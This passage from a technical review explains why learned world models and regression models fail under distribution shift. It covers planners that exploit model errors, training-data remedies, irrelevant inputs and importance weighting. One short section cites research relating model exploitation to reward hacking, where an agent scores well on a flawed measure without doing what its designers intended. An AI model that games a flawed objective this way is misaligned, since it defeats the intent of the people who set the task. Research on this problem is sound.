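| TwoRoom | 89.3 | 100 | 100 | 90.0 | 76.0 | 100 |
| TR-Route | 80.7 | 100 | 100 | 73.3 | 62.0 | 100 |
| Push-T | 84.7 | 84.7 | 74.0 | 43.3 | 5.3 | 92.7 |
| Avoid-T | 27.3 | 85.3 | 11.3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Stack-T | 46.0 | 32.0 | 40.7 | 19.3 | 4.0 | 70.7 |
| Anti-goal | 56.7 | 50.7 | 42.0 | 14.0 | 5.3 | 81.3 |
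| Insert-Peg | 26.7 | 70.0 | 35.3 | 63.3 | 2.4 | 74.0 |
| Avoid-Peg | 28.0 | 74.0 | 37.3 | 68.7 | 35.3 | 92.0 |
| Extract-Peg | 6.0 | 24.0 | 11.3 | 18.7 | 9.3 | 16.7 |
| Cube | 30.7 | 72.7 | 60.0 | 30.7 | 10.7 | 30.0 |
| Cube-Hop | 7.3 | 75.3 | 88.7 | 48.7 | 6.0 | 95.3 |
| Cube-Diagonal | 27.3 | 52.0 | 55.3 | 34.7 | 7.3 | 18.7 |

LeWM's success rate fell from 84.7% on Push-T to 27.3% on Avoid-T, DINO-WM's from 74% to 11.3%, and DriftWorld's from 43.3% to zero, even though Avoid-T looks easier because the agent only has to move through empty space. IRASim also fell to zero, but it had rarely succeeded at Push-T. The predictors given the true state solved nearly every Avoid-T episode, so the logged movements contained enough information to learn its dynamics. The other models may have done worse partly because unfamiliar combinations of agent and block also produce unfamiliar images.

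Sensorimotor WM's success rate did not fall on Avoid-T. Its training includes an extra objective, recovering the action from two consecutive compressed states, which discourages it from discarding the effects of actions. This objective was not enough on Stack-T, where its success rate was only 32%. Variants that require unusual contact with an object also hurt the predictors that use the true state. The true-state predictor in the table had a one-step error on Stack-T 476 times its very small error on Push-T.

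The pattern is not uniform, since DINO-WM improved from 60% on Cube to 88.7% on Cube-Hop. Average prediction error does not reliably indicate planning success. DriftWorld's one-step error was 29% lower on recorded Avoid-T episodes than on Push-T, yet it never succeeded at Avoid-T. Error on recorded episodes does not cover the unrecorded action sequences that the planner queries, and the average error over an image can be small even when the predicted agent is in the wrong place.

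Nam and colleagues tested directly whether LeWM ignores actions. They kept a training state fixed, replaced its logged action with nine alternatives from the familiar range, and measured how much LeWM's internal representation of the prediction changed. It changed less in regions where the goal strongly constrained the expert's behavior. In Push-T, for example, the expert usually heads for the block when it is far away. This is only correlational evidence, and low sensitivity can be correct, as when an agent pushes against a wall. Still, the result fits the proof and would explain why a planner struggles to steer the agent away from the block.

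Errors also grew along rollouts on the familiar task, Push-T. LeWM's mean squared error was about 23 times as large after five consecutive predictions as after one. The typical error, measured by the square root, therefore grew almost fivefold, close to the 5ε that the earlier formula gives for L = 1.

### Planners that find the model's mistakes

Searching over more action sequences can make this worse. Suppose a planner compares 300 sequences that are equally good in reality, and the model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed. The predicted value of the top-ranked sequence will then exceed its true value by about 2.9 standard deviations on average, even if the model is unbiased.

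Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect by executing the current plan after every round of a search. On a navigation task called Wall, DINO-WM's plans succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds of the cross-entropy method, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

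Keeping actions within the range of the training data only partly helped. It lowered the share of lost problems on Wall from 52% to 37%, but left it at 16% on a cube task where few actions had been out of range. There, the planner combined familiar actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. The predicted cost was barely better than guessing at separating failing plans from successful ones.

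A correction that did not require retraining the world model worked better. A small network estimates the sum of the actions between two consecutive predicted states, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions disagree with that estimate. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76%. Part of the problem on Wall came from position labels that did not match the images, and a model fine-tuned on corrected labels reached 82%.

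Planners that follow the model's gradients are also vulnerable. In Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues' *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), gradient descent found plans on a maze task that looked good in the model but failed in the simulator, while the cross-entropy method showed almost no gap between the two. Tian and colleagues found no lost problems on that task with DINO-WM and the cross-entropy method, but their results on Wall show that the method is not this robust on every task.

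*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) relates the problem to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a flawed measure of success without doing what its designers wanted. It gives a construction that turns any case of model exploitation into a case of reward hacking, and shows that no construction works in the other direction.

### Changing the data

Collecting some of the training data with the policy that will be deployed limits the density ratio. If a share α of the data comes from that policy, no input can be more than 1/α times as likely in deployment as in training. A share of 10% would lower the earlier bound from 4.5 to 0.9 if the average training error stayed at 0.001.

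Agents that learn while acting usually keep data from all their past policies. Suppose ten policies contributed equally to the log. Giving the newest policy's data half of the total weight lowers the maximum density ratio for that policy from 10 to 2. This adds noise, because the weighted log is only about as informative as an equally weighted log 36% of its size. It also gives less weight to older situations that a later policy may visit again.

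Fresh data may not help a planner, however, since the planner searches for new errors after each retraining. Agrawal and colleagues executed the plans that gradient descent had found, added the real outcomes to the training data, and retrained the model, but planning did not improve. It did improve when they trained the model on expert transitions with small changes to states and actions, chosen to increase the model's error. Gradient-based planning then matched or beat the cross-entropy method in a tenth of the time. They attribute this to predictions that vary more smoothly with the actions, which leaves fewer false optima for the planner to settle in.

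More evidence supports broadening the training data's coverage. Hansen and Wang (*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, 2026) trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and found that its errors were concentrated where data were sparse. Some tasks had far more frames than others, so Hansen and Wang continued training with every task sampled equally often. This made rollouts more accurate and more responsive to actions, without new data.

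They then fine-tuned the model on ten new tasks, with 50 trajectories per task from different sources. The action ratio below is the model's one-step error when actions are shuffled between examples, divided by its error with the correct actions. A ratio of 1 means the model ignores actions.

| Source of new data | Action ratio | Planning score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.29 | 0.276 |
| No movement | 1.55 | 0.163 |
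| Random actions | 2.00 | 0.228 |
| Seeking out the model's likely errors | 2.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 2.04 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 2.42 | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | 2.34 | 0.390 |

Data from random actions made the model more responsive to actions but lowered its planning score, perhaps because random actions rarely reach the states that matter for the task. Human play gave more accurate rollouts than expert data but the same planning score. The scores come from only three episodes per task, so small differences are weak evidence. The combined data were also larger, which may confound comparisons with them.

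### Robot video models trained on successes

Robot video models often learn from demonstrations in which a person completes the task. These demonstrations rarely include a dropped cup or a missed grasp, but a model used to evaluate policies has to predict such failures. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapted a video model to a real robot arm using only successful demonstrations, then gave it 71 action sequences that had failed on the arm. In an automatic comparison with recorded outcomes, 65 of the 71 predicted videos looked more like successes than failures.

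Their remedy, CureWM, alters the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by making the robot release an object too early. The researchers execute the altered actions and fine-tune the model on the recorded attempts, both failures and successes. On the real arm, a model trained further on successes alone made success-like predictions for 27 of 30 new failures, while the model trained with CureWM did so for 10 of 30. In a simulated set of tasks, the share of failures that the model rated as likely successes fell from 79.6% to 30.2%, but the share of successes that it wrongly rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%.

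When trained on the same successful examples plus 140 altered demonstrations that failed, the model rated successful actions an average of 0.124 higher than failing ones. When the 140 failures came from running the robot's current policy instead, the gap was only 0.014, mostly because the model lowered its ratings for everything. Altered demonstrations share their opening actions with a success, which may help the model learn what the later actions change. But the test failures were also altered demonstrations, so the comparison favored training on them.

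Other developers combine several sources of training data. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) describes a video model trained on successes, near-successes and failures. It is adapted to new settings with about 50 successful and 50 failed trajectories per task. *ProWorld* (2026) adds policy rollouts and simulated failures to demonstrations. However, *WorldFailBench* (2026) compares seven world models with reference environments and finds that a model can agree on outcomes without reproducing how, when or under what conditions a policy fails.

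In Xu and colleagues' experiments, better failure prediction did not improve control either. On the main simulated tasks, the robot succeeded 96.6% of the time with CureWM and 96.8% after the same amount of training on the original data. In simulated kitchen tasks, fine-tuning on altered grasps improved failure detection but initially reduced success at opening a drawer from 28 to 17 of 30 attempts. Longer training raised it to 26.

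## What an irrelevant input costs a fitted model

The clock in the robot's room has no influence on door A, so the best predictor of the door's next angle has a coefficient of zero on the clock. A model fitted to a finite log almost always has a nonzero one, because the random part of the door's movement happens to correlate slightly with the clock in that log, and least squares fits this coincidence along with the real effects. The model's prediction for door A then changes when the clock reading does.

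The damage depends on how large these accidental coefficients are and how far the inputs shift in deployment. For linear regression, we can calculate it exactly.

### The excess error of least squares

Suppose the target is y = xᵀβ + ε, where x is a list of p inputs, β holds the true coefficients (zero for every irrelevant input), and ε is independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². The inputs have mean zero in both training and deployment. Their covariance matrix is Σ_S in training, where they are Gaussian, and Σ_T in deployment. The builders fit all p coefficients, without an intercept, to n logged examples.

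Let X be the table of logged inputs, with one row per example. Least squares gives

β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = β + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε

The estimate is right on average, and its covariance for a given table is σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. For a new input x, the prediction is off by xᵀ(β̂ − β). The average of its square over deployment inputs is σ² Tr(Σ_T (XᵀX)⁻¹). XᵀX differs from log to log, but for Gaussian inputs it follows a Wishart distribution, whose inverse averages Σ_S⁻¹/(n − p − 1) as long as n is greater than p + 1. The expected excess error is therefore

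σ² Tr(Σ_T Σ_S⁻¹) / (n − p − 1)

Without a shift, the trace is p and the expression becomes σ²p/(n − p − 1). Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) give this formula in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*. For large n, it matches the general Fisher-information rate of Ge and colleagues.

The result does not depend on the true coefficients, so an irrelevant input adds as much error as a relevant one that varies in the same way. It does depend on the noise variance, so irrelevant inputs would do no harm in a simulator without randomness, where a well-specified linear model would estimate every zero coefficient as exactly zero once the log had p linearly independent examples.

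With an intercept, a change in the average inputs matters too. Hou and Zheng (2026), in *Target-Aware Linear Regression Under Distribution Shift*, give the version for large n:

(σ²/n) [1 + Tr(Σ_T Σ_S⁻¹) + (μ_T − μ_S)ᵀ Σ_S⁻¹ (μ_T − μ_S)]

where μ_S and μ_T are the average inputs in training and deployment. For independent inputs, the last term adds up how many training standard deviations each average has moved, squared.

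### Ninety-five useless sensors

Suppose the log contains 1,000 transitions with 100 independent inputs, each with variance 1. Five of them affect door A, and the other 95 are readings from elsewhere in the building. The denominator is 899, so each coefficient is typically off by σ/√899, or 0.033σ. Each error is small, but the squares of all 100 add up to an excess error of 100σ²/899, or 0.111σ². A model with only the five relevant inputs has an excess error of 5σ²/994, or 0.005σ².

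Then the 95 sensors start to vary three times as much. Each of their coefficient errors now multiplies a reading three times as large, so it contributes nine times as much to the squared error. The trace is 5 + 95 × 9 = 860, and the excess error rises to 0.957σ². That is almost as much as the door's own randomness, although nothing that affects door A has changed. The excess error of the model without the 95 sensors stays at 0.005σ².

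One input can do similar damage if its average moves far enough. Suppose one sensor counts the hours since its installation, and the log covers one month. The counter's standard deviation in the log is about 0.29 months, so nine months later it reads about 31 standard deviations above its training average. In Hou and Zheng's formula, this raises the excess error from about 0.10σ² to 1.07σ². Timestamps, step counters and battery wear also move away from their training averages over time.

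### Two doors that usually move together

Even a single irrelevant input can add a lot to a model's prediction error if it is correlated with a relevant one. Suppose the robot always gives the same push, and door A's next angle depends linearly on its current angle. Both doors' angles have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation in the log is 0.99 because people usually open them together. The log has 103 transitions, so n − p − 1 is 100 for a model with both doors.

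The log determines the sum of the two coefficients well, but it contains little information about how to divide that sum between the doors. Dividing it requires data in which the doors are at different angles, and in the log the difference between their angles has a variance of only 0.02. In deployment, people open the doors independently, and this variance rises to 2.

Each diagonal entry of Σ_S⁻¹ is 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50.25, so the trace is 100.5 and the excess error is 1.005σ². A model that uses only door A has an excess error of σ²/101, or about 0.010σ².

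A test on held-out transitions from the same log would hardly show the problem. Without a shift, the model with both doors has an excess error of 0.020σ², so its total error including noise is 1.02σ², compared with 1.01σ² for the model with one door.

As the correlation ρ approaches 1, the trace 2/(1 − ρ²) grows without limit. At 0.999 the excess error is already 10σ². At 1, XᵀX has no inverse, and the log is not enough to determine which door matters. If the true coefficients are 1 for door A and 0 for door B, then 0 and 1 fit the log equally well, as does any other pair that adds to 1. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these pairs, so the fitting method needs another rule to choose one. Choosing the smallest coefficients, for example, gives one half to each door. Once the doors move independently, that pair has an excess error of 0.5, and the pair that relies entirely on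 door B has an excess error of 2, regardless of the size of the log.

Recording transitions with the doors at unrelated angles would help much more. When the angles have a correlation of 0.99, one such transition carries on average as much information about the division as 100 ordinary ones.

Deleting an input also requires knowing which one to delete. If the true coefficient of door A equals σ, and the builders keep whichever door predicts better on its own in the log, they will keep door B in about 24% of logs, by my calculation from the same assumptions.

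Their excess error in deployment is then almost 2σ², compared with 0.01σ² when they choose correctly. The average over many logs is about 0.48σ², which is still better than keeping both doors, but this average doesn't show that one log out of four leads to a serious failure.

### More data, penalties and trees

The extra error from irrelevant inputs falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, but after a shift, reducing it to a given level can take many more transitions. With all 100 sensors and the tripled variation, the robot would need about 171,000 transitions to match the accuracy it would get from 1,000 using only the five relevant inputs. In the two-door example, it would need about 10,150 instead of 103.

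Knowing the target's distribution in deployment helps little. Hou and Zheng study estimators that adjust the coefficients until the predictions match a known average and variance of the target. When noise is low, their formulas imply that this would reduce the error in the 100-sensor example by about as much as one coefficient contributes, because knowing the variance constrains only one of the hundred directions.

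Most methods that reduce the harm from irrelevant inputs make the model prefer few inputs, but ridge regression does not. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues, 2024) explains why. An algorithm is rotation invariant if rotating all training and test inputs in the same way leaves its predictions unchanged. A rotation replaces the original inputs with mixtures of them, so such an algorithm cannot favor solutions that use only a few of the originals. Least squares and ridge regression are rotation invariant. A neural network is too if its first layer connects to every input, its initial weights are random with no preferred direction, and it is trained with plain gradient descent.

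Warmuth and colleagues consider a target that equals one of d inputs plus noise, with m times as many examples as inputs. They prove that every rotation-invariant algorithm has an expected excess error of at least

((d − 1)/d) · σ²/(σ² + m)

With 100 inputs, 1,000 examples and σ² = 1, this is 0.09, and plain least squares achieves 0.1. Neither a ridge penalty nor early stopping can therefore improve on plain least squares by much.

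*Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for classification. If s of the d inputs matter, rotation-invariant algorithms have an excess loss of at least order (d − 1)/n, while a simple alternative achieves order s log(d)/n. The alternative replaces each weight with a product of two parameters that both start small. Each parameter's gradient is proportional to the other parameter, so weights grow faster as they get larger, and useless ones are still near zero when training stops. Warmuth and colleagues also found that Adam, a widely used training method, learns the noise before the signal in their linear examples.

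Neither paper considers a shift, but Pathak and Ma (2024), in *On the design-dependent suboptimality of the Lasso*, do. They assume that inputs have variance 1 in every direction in deployment and at least 1/B in the log. The best possible worst-case error is then of order

σ²B · s log(ed/s) / n

With 5 relevant inputs out of 100, s log(ed/s) is about 20, compared with 100 for least squares. The shift still multiplies the error by up to B. A simple method attains this rate. It fits every coefficient by least squares, then moves each one toward zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero.

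LASSO, the best-known sparse method, penalizes the absolute values of the coefficients during fitting, and its error can be much larger than the optimum. In an example with as many inputs as observations and B = √n, the optimal error falls roughly as log(n)/√n, but LASSO's worst-case error does not shrink as data accumulate, even if someone who knows the true coefficients sets the penalty. A penalty strong enough to suppress noise in the inputs that varied a lot in the logged data also removes the real effects of inputs that hardly varied.

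Each split in a decision tree uses one input, and the algorithm picks the split that most reduces the training error, so a useless input is rarely chosen over a useful one. Trees also limit the damage from extreme values. A counter far above its training range falls in the same branch as the highest logged readings, so raising it further has no effect. But when two inputs are nearly identical, a tree may easily split on the wrong one.

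### When the model class is too simple

The added error described so far comes from noise, and enough data would remove it. But if the model class is misspecified, an irrelevant input can act as a proxy for whatever the model can't express, and its coefficient then stays away from zero even with unlimited data.

The heavy door from earlier turns through an angle of x² after a push of x seconds, with pushes spread evenly between zero and one second. The best straight-line fit has a mean squared error of 1/180. Suppose the model also receives a reading from a gauge on the robot's motor, equal to x² plus independent noise with variance 1/180. The gauge is irrelevant once x is known. But a model that is linear in x and the gauge reading gives the gauge a coefficient of one half, because the reading contains information about the curve that the straight line misses. This halves the training error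 to 1/360.

If the motor is still warm from earlier work and the gauge reads 1 too high, every prediction rises by 0.5. The mean squared error becomes 91/360, about 45 times that of the straight line fitted without the gauge. If the model class had included x², the gauge's fitted coefficient would have been zero.

Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, simulated data with five relevant and five irrelevant inputs. The outcome depended partly on a product of three relevant inputs, which their linear models left out. They selected training examples in a way that made one irrelevant input correlate with the outcome. More data did not reduce the total error in the irrelevant inputs' coefficients, which was 0.331 with 1,000 examples and 0.338 with 4,000. LASSO and ridge regression did slightly worse, at 0.340 and 0.341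 with 4,000 examples. A sparsity penalty is unlikely to remove an input that improves the fit. The correlated input remained useful on test data where the correlation was similar, but caused large errors where it had reversed.

Correlated inputs also make this worse. *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting* (2019) shows that near-linear dependence among inputs can inflate a small misspecification error without limit. In the two-door example, even a slight association between the missing term and the difference in angles would produce a large coefficient, because that difference hardly varied in the log.

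A more flexible model removes this kind of error. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (2022) notes that if the model were not misspecified, least squares or a neural network could learn the right variables directly. But a more flexible model usually has more parameters, which increase the error from noise.

### SCM3K: 3,450 tests with a known Markov boundary

To measure how much irrelevant inputs hurt a fitted model in practice, researchers need to know which inputs are irrelevant. Wan and colleagues therefore used SCM3K, a collection of 3,450 synthetic prediction tasks. Each task comes from a random network of variables in which every variable depends on its direct causes plus noise. One variable is the target, and the target's Markov boundary can be read from the network.

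Each task has 1,000 examples and between 40 and 1,000 inputs. The tasks cover six kinds of equations, some linear and some not. The boundary contains between 10% and 90% of the inputs in tasks with up to 100 inputs, and between 5% and 95% in larger ones. Wan and colleagues trained six regression methods twice on each task, once with all the inputs and once with only those in the true boundary. The table shows the median reduction in root mean squared error from using only the boundary.

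| Method | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 35% |
| Neural network | 24% |
| TabICL | 18% |
| TabPFN | 12% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 4% |
| LASSO | 2% |

TabICL and TabPFN are tabular foundation models pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. They make predictions for a new table without further training.

This order fits the theory, since ridge regression, which gained the most, does not favor models with few inputs, while LASSO and XGBoost already select inputs as they fit. The gains were small below 200 inputs and grew with the number of irrelevant ones, and the kind of equation made little difference. The formula for least squares also predicts a reduction that grows with the number of inputs. With 1,000 training examples and a tenth of the inputs in the boundary, the predicted reduction is about 5% for 100 inputs, 21% for 400 and 53% for 800.

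The 12% for TabPFN contrasts with the results in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (Hu and Ghelichi, 2026). Hu and Ghelichi gave TabPFN 1,500 training examples with two informative inputs and increased the total number of inputs from 4 to 512. Its performance stayed high and stable, both when the added inputs were random and when up to 128 of them were nonlinear transformations of the informative ones. However, the task was two-class classification, scored by how well the model ranked the examples. Small errors in the predicted values can leave a ranking unchanged but still count in SCM3K. Two strong inputs may also be easier to pick out than dozens of weaker ones.

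### Estimated boundaries

Outside a simulation, model builders don't know the true boundary, so Wan and colleagues tested three algorithms that estimate it from data. GES finished only 9.4% of the 80-input tasks within the computing budget, and none of the 100-input tasks. Grow-Shrink and HITON-MB reached 200 inputs, which is about where knowing the boundary starts to have a large benefit.

The last three columns below show how often a method predicted better with the estimated boundary than with all the inputs.

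| Inputs | Algorithm | Share of boundary found | Share of selection that is correct | Ridge | TabPFN | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Grow-Shrink | 69% | 84% | 48.6% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| 40 | HITON-MB | 43% | 76% | 10.5% | 5.0% | 25.3% |
| 100 | Grow-Shrink | 61% | 71% | 35.4% | 39.1% | 43.8% |
| 100 | HITON-MB | 18% | 58% | 1.7% | 0% | 8.3% |
| 200 | Grow-Shrink | 75% | 57% | 98.9% | 37.4% | 77.9% |
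| 200 | HITON-MB | 49% | 82% | 58.0% | 1.1% | 55.8% |

In most of these combinations, using all the inputs worked better. The main exception was Grow-Shrink with 200 inputs, which helped ridge regression almost every time. There, 43% of the inputs it selected were outside the boundary, the highest share in the table, but it found three quarters of the inputs in the boundary. HITON-MB selected a smaller share of inputs from outside the boundary, but it missed half of those inside and did worse.

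### Missing an input and keeping a useless one

Wan and colleagues tested the two kinds of mistake separately by removing inputs from the true boundary or adding useless ones to it. In every case they report, a missing input did more harm than an extra one. The ratio between the two harms was especially large for LASSO, which extra inputs hardly harm, and it shrank for ridge regression as the number of inputs grew. They estimate that a selection must contain roughly 80% of the boundary before TabPFN does better with it than with all the inputs.

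For least squares without a shift, s irrelevant inputs add about σ²s/n to the error, which shrinks as the log grows. Leaving out a relevant input, however, removes information that no amount of data about the remaining inputs can restore.

For a single input in a well-specified linear model, the comparison is exact. Let b be the input's true coefficient, b̂ its estimate, and r the part of the input that a regression on the other inputs in the log fails to predict. For a given set of logged inputs:

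- Keeping the input adds Var(b̂) · E_T[r²] to the deployment error.
- Dropping it adds b² · E_T[r²].

This follows because the two models' predictions differ by exactly b̂r, and the noise in the smaller model's prediction is uncorrelated with b̂. The error added by keeping the input and the error added by dropping it contain the same factor, so covariate shift multiplies them equally. Dropping the input therefore helps if b² is smaller than Var(b̂) and hurts if b² is larger, regardless of the deployment distribution.

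In the 100-sensor example, dropping a sensor reduces the error only if its true coefficient is below about 0.033σ. In the two-door example the threshold is about 0.71σ, so deleting door B would reduce the error even if it had a moderate real effect on door A. When the builders drop several inputs together, the common factor disappears. Whether dropping the group helps can then depend on whether the shift mostly moves the inputs with real effects or the useless ones.

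### What changes under a shift

The training and test data in SCM3K came from the same distribution, so the study measures how much extra inputs increase error when there is no shift. An increase that is small there can be large in deployment. In the two-door example, deleting door B reduces the root mean squared error by only 0.5% before the shift but by 29% after it. The 2% for LASSO and 4% for XGBoost could include similar cases, where the effect would be much larger after a shift.

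Evidence from real data under a shift is limited. In *Collinearity in ecological niche modeling*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2019) used climate variables to predict where 31 mammal species live. Their method, Maxent, penalizes complexity and so reduces the influence of redundant inputs. In some runs they chose the variables at random, and in others they allowed only variables with pairwise correlations below 0.7. They tested the models either on randomly held-out locations or on a different region.

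Moving to a different region lowered the AUC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, by about 0.05. Performance was worse where the correlations between variables had changed more, as the two-door example suggests. But avoiding highly correlated variables made no measurable difference, whether or not the region changed. The comparison does not isolate the effect of irrelevant inputs, because any of the climate variables might affect where a species lives. Leaving one out may have removed useful information as well as redundancy.

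## Reweighting the training data, and why extra inputs make it fail

Least squares counts every logged example equally. Importance weighting instead counts each one in proportion to its density ratio, so that the weighted log resembles the deployment data. It has three steps:

1. Estimate the density ratio w(x). A common way is to train a classifier to tell logged inputs from deployment inputs, using equal numbers of each. If it gives input x a probability c of coming from deployment, the estimated ratio is c/(1 − c). This step needs deployment inputs but not their outcomes.
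2. Multiply the loss on each logged example by its weight.
3. Fit the model by minimizing the weighted average, (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))².

For any fixed model, this average is an unbiased estimate of the deployment error. Let L(x) be the model's expected loss at input x, which covariate shift leaves unchanged. Then

E_P[w(x)L(x)] = Σ P(x) · (Q(x)/P(x)) · L(x) = Σ Q(x)L(x) = E_Q[L(x)]

In the earlier log of the heavy door, a tenth of the pushes lasted between one and two seconds. If all the deployment pushes are that long, long pushes get a weight of 10 and short ones a weight of 0. With unlimited data, the weighted fit is the best straight line for long pushes, which reduces the error on them from 0.285 to about 0.006.

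The calculation requires P(x) to be positive wherever Q(x) is. If the log contains only short pushes and deployment pushes are spread evenly between zero and two seconds, every logged push has a weight of one half, so the weighted fit is the same line as the unweighted one. Its weighted training error is 1/360, but its deployment error is 121/180, because the long pushes are missing from the sum. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) sets the ratio to zero where the log has no data. This stops the model from extrapolating but adds no information about long pushes.

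### Effective sample size

In the first example, only 100 of every 1,000 logged pushes affect the weighted fit. The effective sample size extends this count to weights of any size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Equal weights give n, and if one example has nearly all the weight, the result is close to 1. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, show that the fraction n_eff/n approaches a fixed value as the log grows:

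1 / E_P[w²] = exp(−D₂(Q‖P))

D₂ is the Rényi divergence of order 2, a measure of how different two distributions are. It is zero when they are identical, and each increase of 1 divides the effective sample size by about 2.7.

Their main example has d independent inputs. Each has mean 0 in training, mean λ in deployment, and variance 1 in both. The weight is a product with one factor per input, exp(λxⱼ − λ²/2), and the average square of each factor is exp(λ²). The fraction left is therefore exp(−dλ²). With λ = 0.5 and 10,000 examples:

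| Inputs | Effective examples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7,788 |
| 5 | 2,865 |
| 10 | 821 |
| 20 | 67 |
| 32 | 3 |

These numbers don't depend on the target. If only the first input affects door A, the other 31 still reduce the effective sample from 7,788 to 3. In an actual log of 10,000 examples, the formula for n_eff would usually give a few dozen rather than 3, because the examples with the largest weights are too rare to appear. The measured value can therefore overstate the effective sample size when the shift is large.

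Ordinary least squares stays accurate under the same shift if the true relationship is linear. The shift raises the trace in its error formula from 32 to 40, so its excess error with 10,000 examples is about 0.004σ².

Maia Polo and Vicente also simulated a target that depended only on the first input. They trained decision trees on a million examples with the exact weights, and the error still rose as they added inputs. They chose trees because irrelevant inputs have little direct effect on them, so the weights probably caused most of the increase in error.

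### Removing inputs before weighting

Write a for the inputs that remain and b for those removed. The density ratio of a alone is an average of the full ratio:

Q(a)/P(a) = Σ_b P(b | a) · w(a, b)

Averaging over b can't increase the mean squared weight, so removing inputs can't lower the population effective sample size. The effective sample size stays the same only if b has the same distribution given a in training and deployment.

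Maia Polo and Vicente extend this result to inputs chosen using data. Their theorem requires the choice to be independent of both the examples later used to fit the model and the deployment inputs it will make predictions for. Builders can meet this requirement by setting aside part of the log for choosing inputs. The theorem covers only the weights, and the remaining inputs must still be sufficient to predict the target.

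In the earlier example of two doors that usually move together, removing door B from the inputs raises the population fraction from zero to one. For Gaussian inputs, the average squared weight is infinite if the variance in any direction at least doubles. The variance of the difference between the doors' angles rises from 0.02 to 2, so the fraction is zero with both doors as inputs. Door A's distribution does not change, so without door B every weight is 1 and all the data in the log counts fully.

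To test selection on real data, Maia Polo and Vicente took ten regression datasets with up to 8,000 examples each. They added random noise inputs to datasets with fewer than 32 inputs, so that every dataset had at least 32. They split the data into training and test sets along random directions, adjusting the splits until the effective sample size was below 1%. From 7,200 simulated splits, they kept the 75 per dataset in which the shift did the most harm.

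They trained decision trees in four ways: with all inputs and no weights, with all inputs and the true weights, with all inputs and estimated weights, and with selected inputs and estimated weights. The table gives the mean squared error relative to the unweighted trees, so values below 1 are improvements.

| Dataset | Original inputs | Average number selected | True weights, all inputs | Estimated weights, all inputs | Estimated weights, selected inputs |
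|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 7 | 4.2 | 1.42 | 1.25 | 0.92 |
| Ailerons | 40 | 5.2 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Bank32nh | 32 | 10.0 | 1.29 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| California housing | 8 | 5.3 | 1.50 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| CPU activity | 21 | 9.9 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Delta ailerons | 5 | 3.2 | 1.39 | 1.25 | 0.92 |
| Elevators | 18 | 8.0 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Fried | 10 | 4.5 | 1.60 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
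| Puma32H | 32 | 1.9 | 2.24 | 1.45 | 1.77 |
| Wine quality | 11 | 9.6 | 1.31 | 1.24 | 0.97 |

They repeated the experiment as classification, predicting whether the target was above its median. Across all 20 comparisons, using the true weights with all inputs did worse than using no weights 19 times. Selecting inputs before weighting did better than the true weights with all inputs every time. It also beat the unweighted trees 15 times and tied with them once.

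The researchers did not include a tree with selected inputs and no weights, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of selection from that of weighting. They also selected inputs using the training data, which the theorem does not allow, and kept only the most damaging shifts.

Estimated weights did better than true ones in 19 of the 20 comparisons, probably because the estimates were less extreme. Some methods make the weights less extreme on purpose by raising them to a power α between 0 and 1. In the Gaussian example with 32 inputs, α = 0.5 increases the effective sample size from 3 to about 1,350. The model is then fitted for inputs with mean 0.25, halfway between the training and deployment means. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that the usual methods choose a single exponent and ignore the uncertainty in that choice.

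The ratio is also harder to estimate with more inputs. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) derive error bounds in which the part due to estimating the weights falls as m^(−β/(2β+p)), apart from logarithmic factors. Here m is the number of examples used to estimate the ratio, p is the number of inputs, and β measures how smooth the ratio's logarithm is. With β = 2, halving this part of the bound takes about six times as much data for one input and about 260,000 times as much for 32 inputs.

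### When weighting is needed at all

Weighting helps only if it corrects a larger error than it adds. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) study this for kernel ridge regression, which applies ridge regression to functions of the inputs. Depending on the functions, the model can be limited to straight lines or can approximate almost any smooth curve.

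The fitted model provably converges to the best approximation in its class, where "best" depends on the weights. It is the best approximation for the training distribution if the data are unweighted, and for the deployment distribution if they are weighted by the true density ratio. These two approximations differ only when the model class is misspecified, so the classical result for simpler models carries over to flexible ones.

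Flexible classes can be misspecified too. For example, a class of smooth functions doesn't contain the sharp bend where a door hits its stop. But a more flexible class usually has a smaller approximation error, so there is less for weighting to correct. Gogolashvili and colleagues also show that capping large weights at a suitable threshold can make the error fall faster than using the true ratio.

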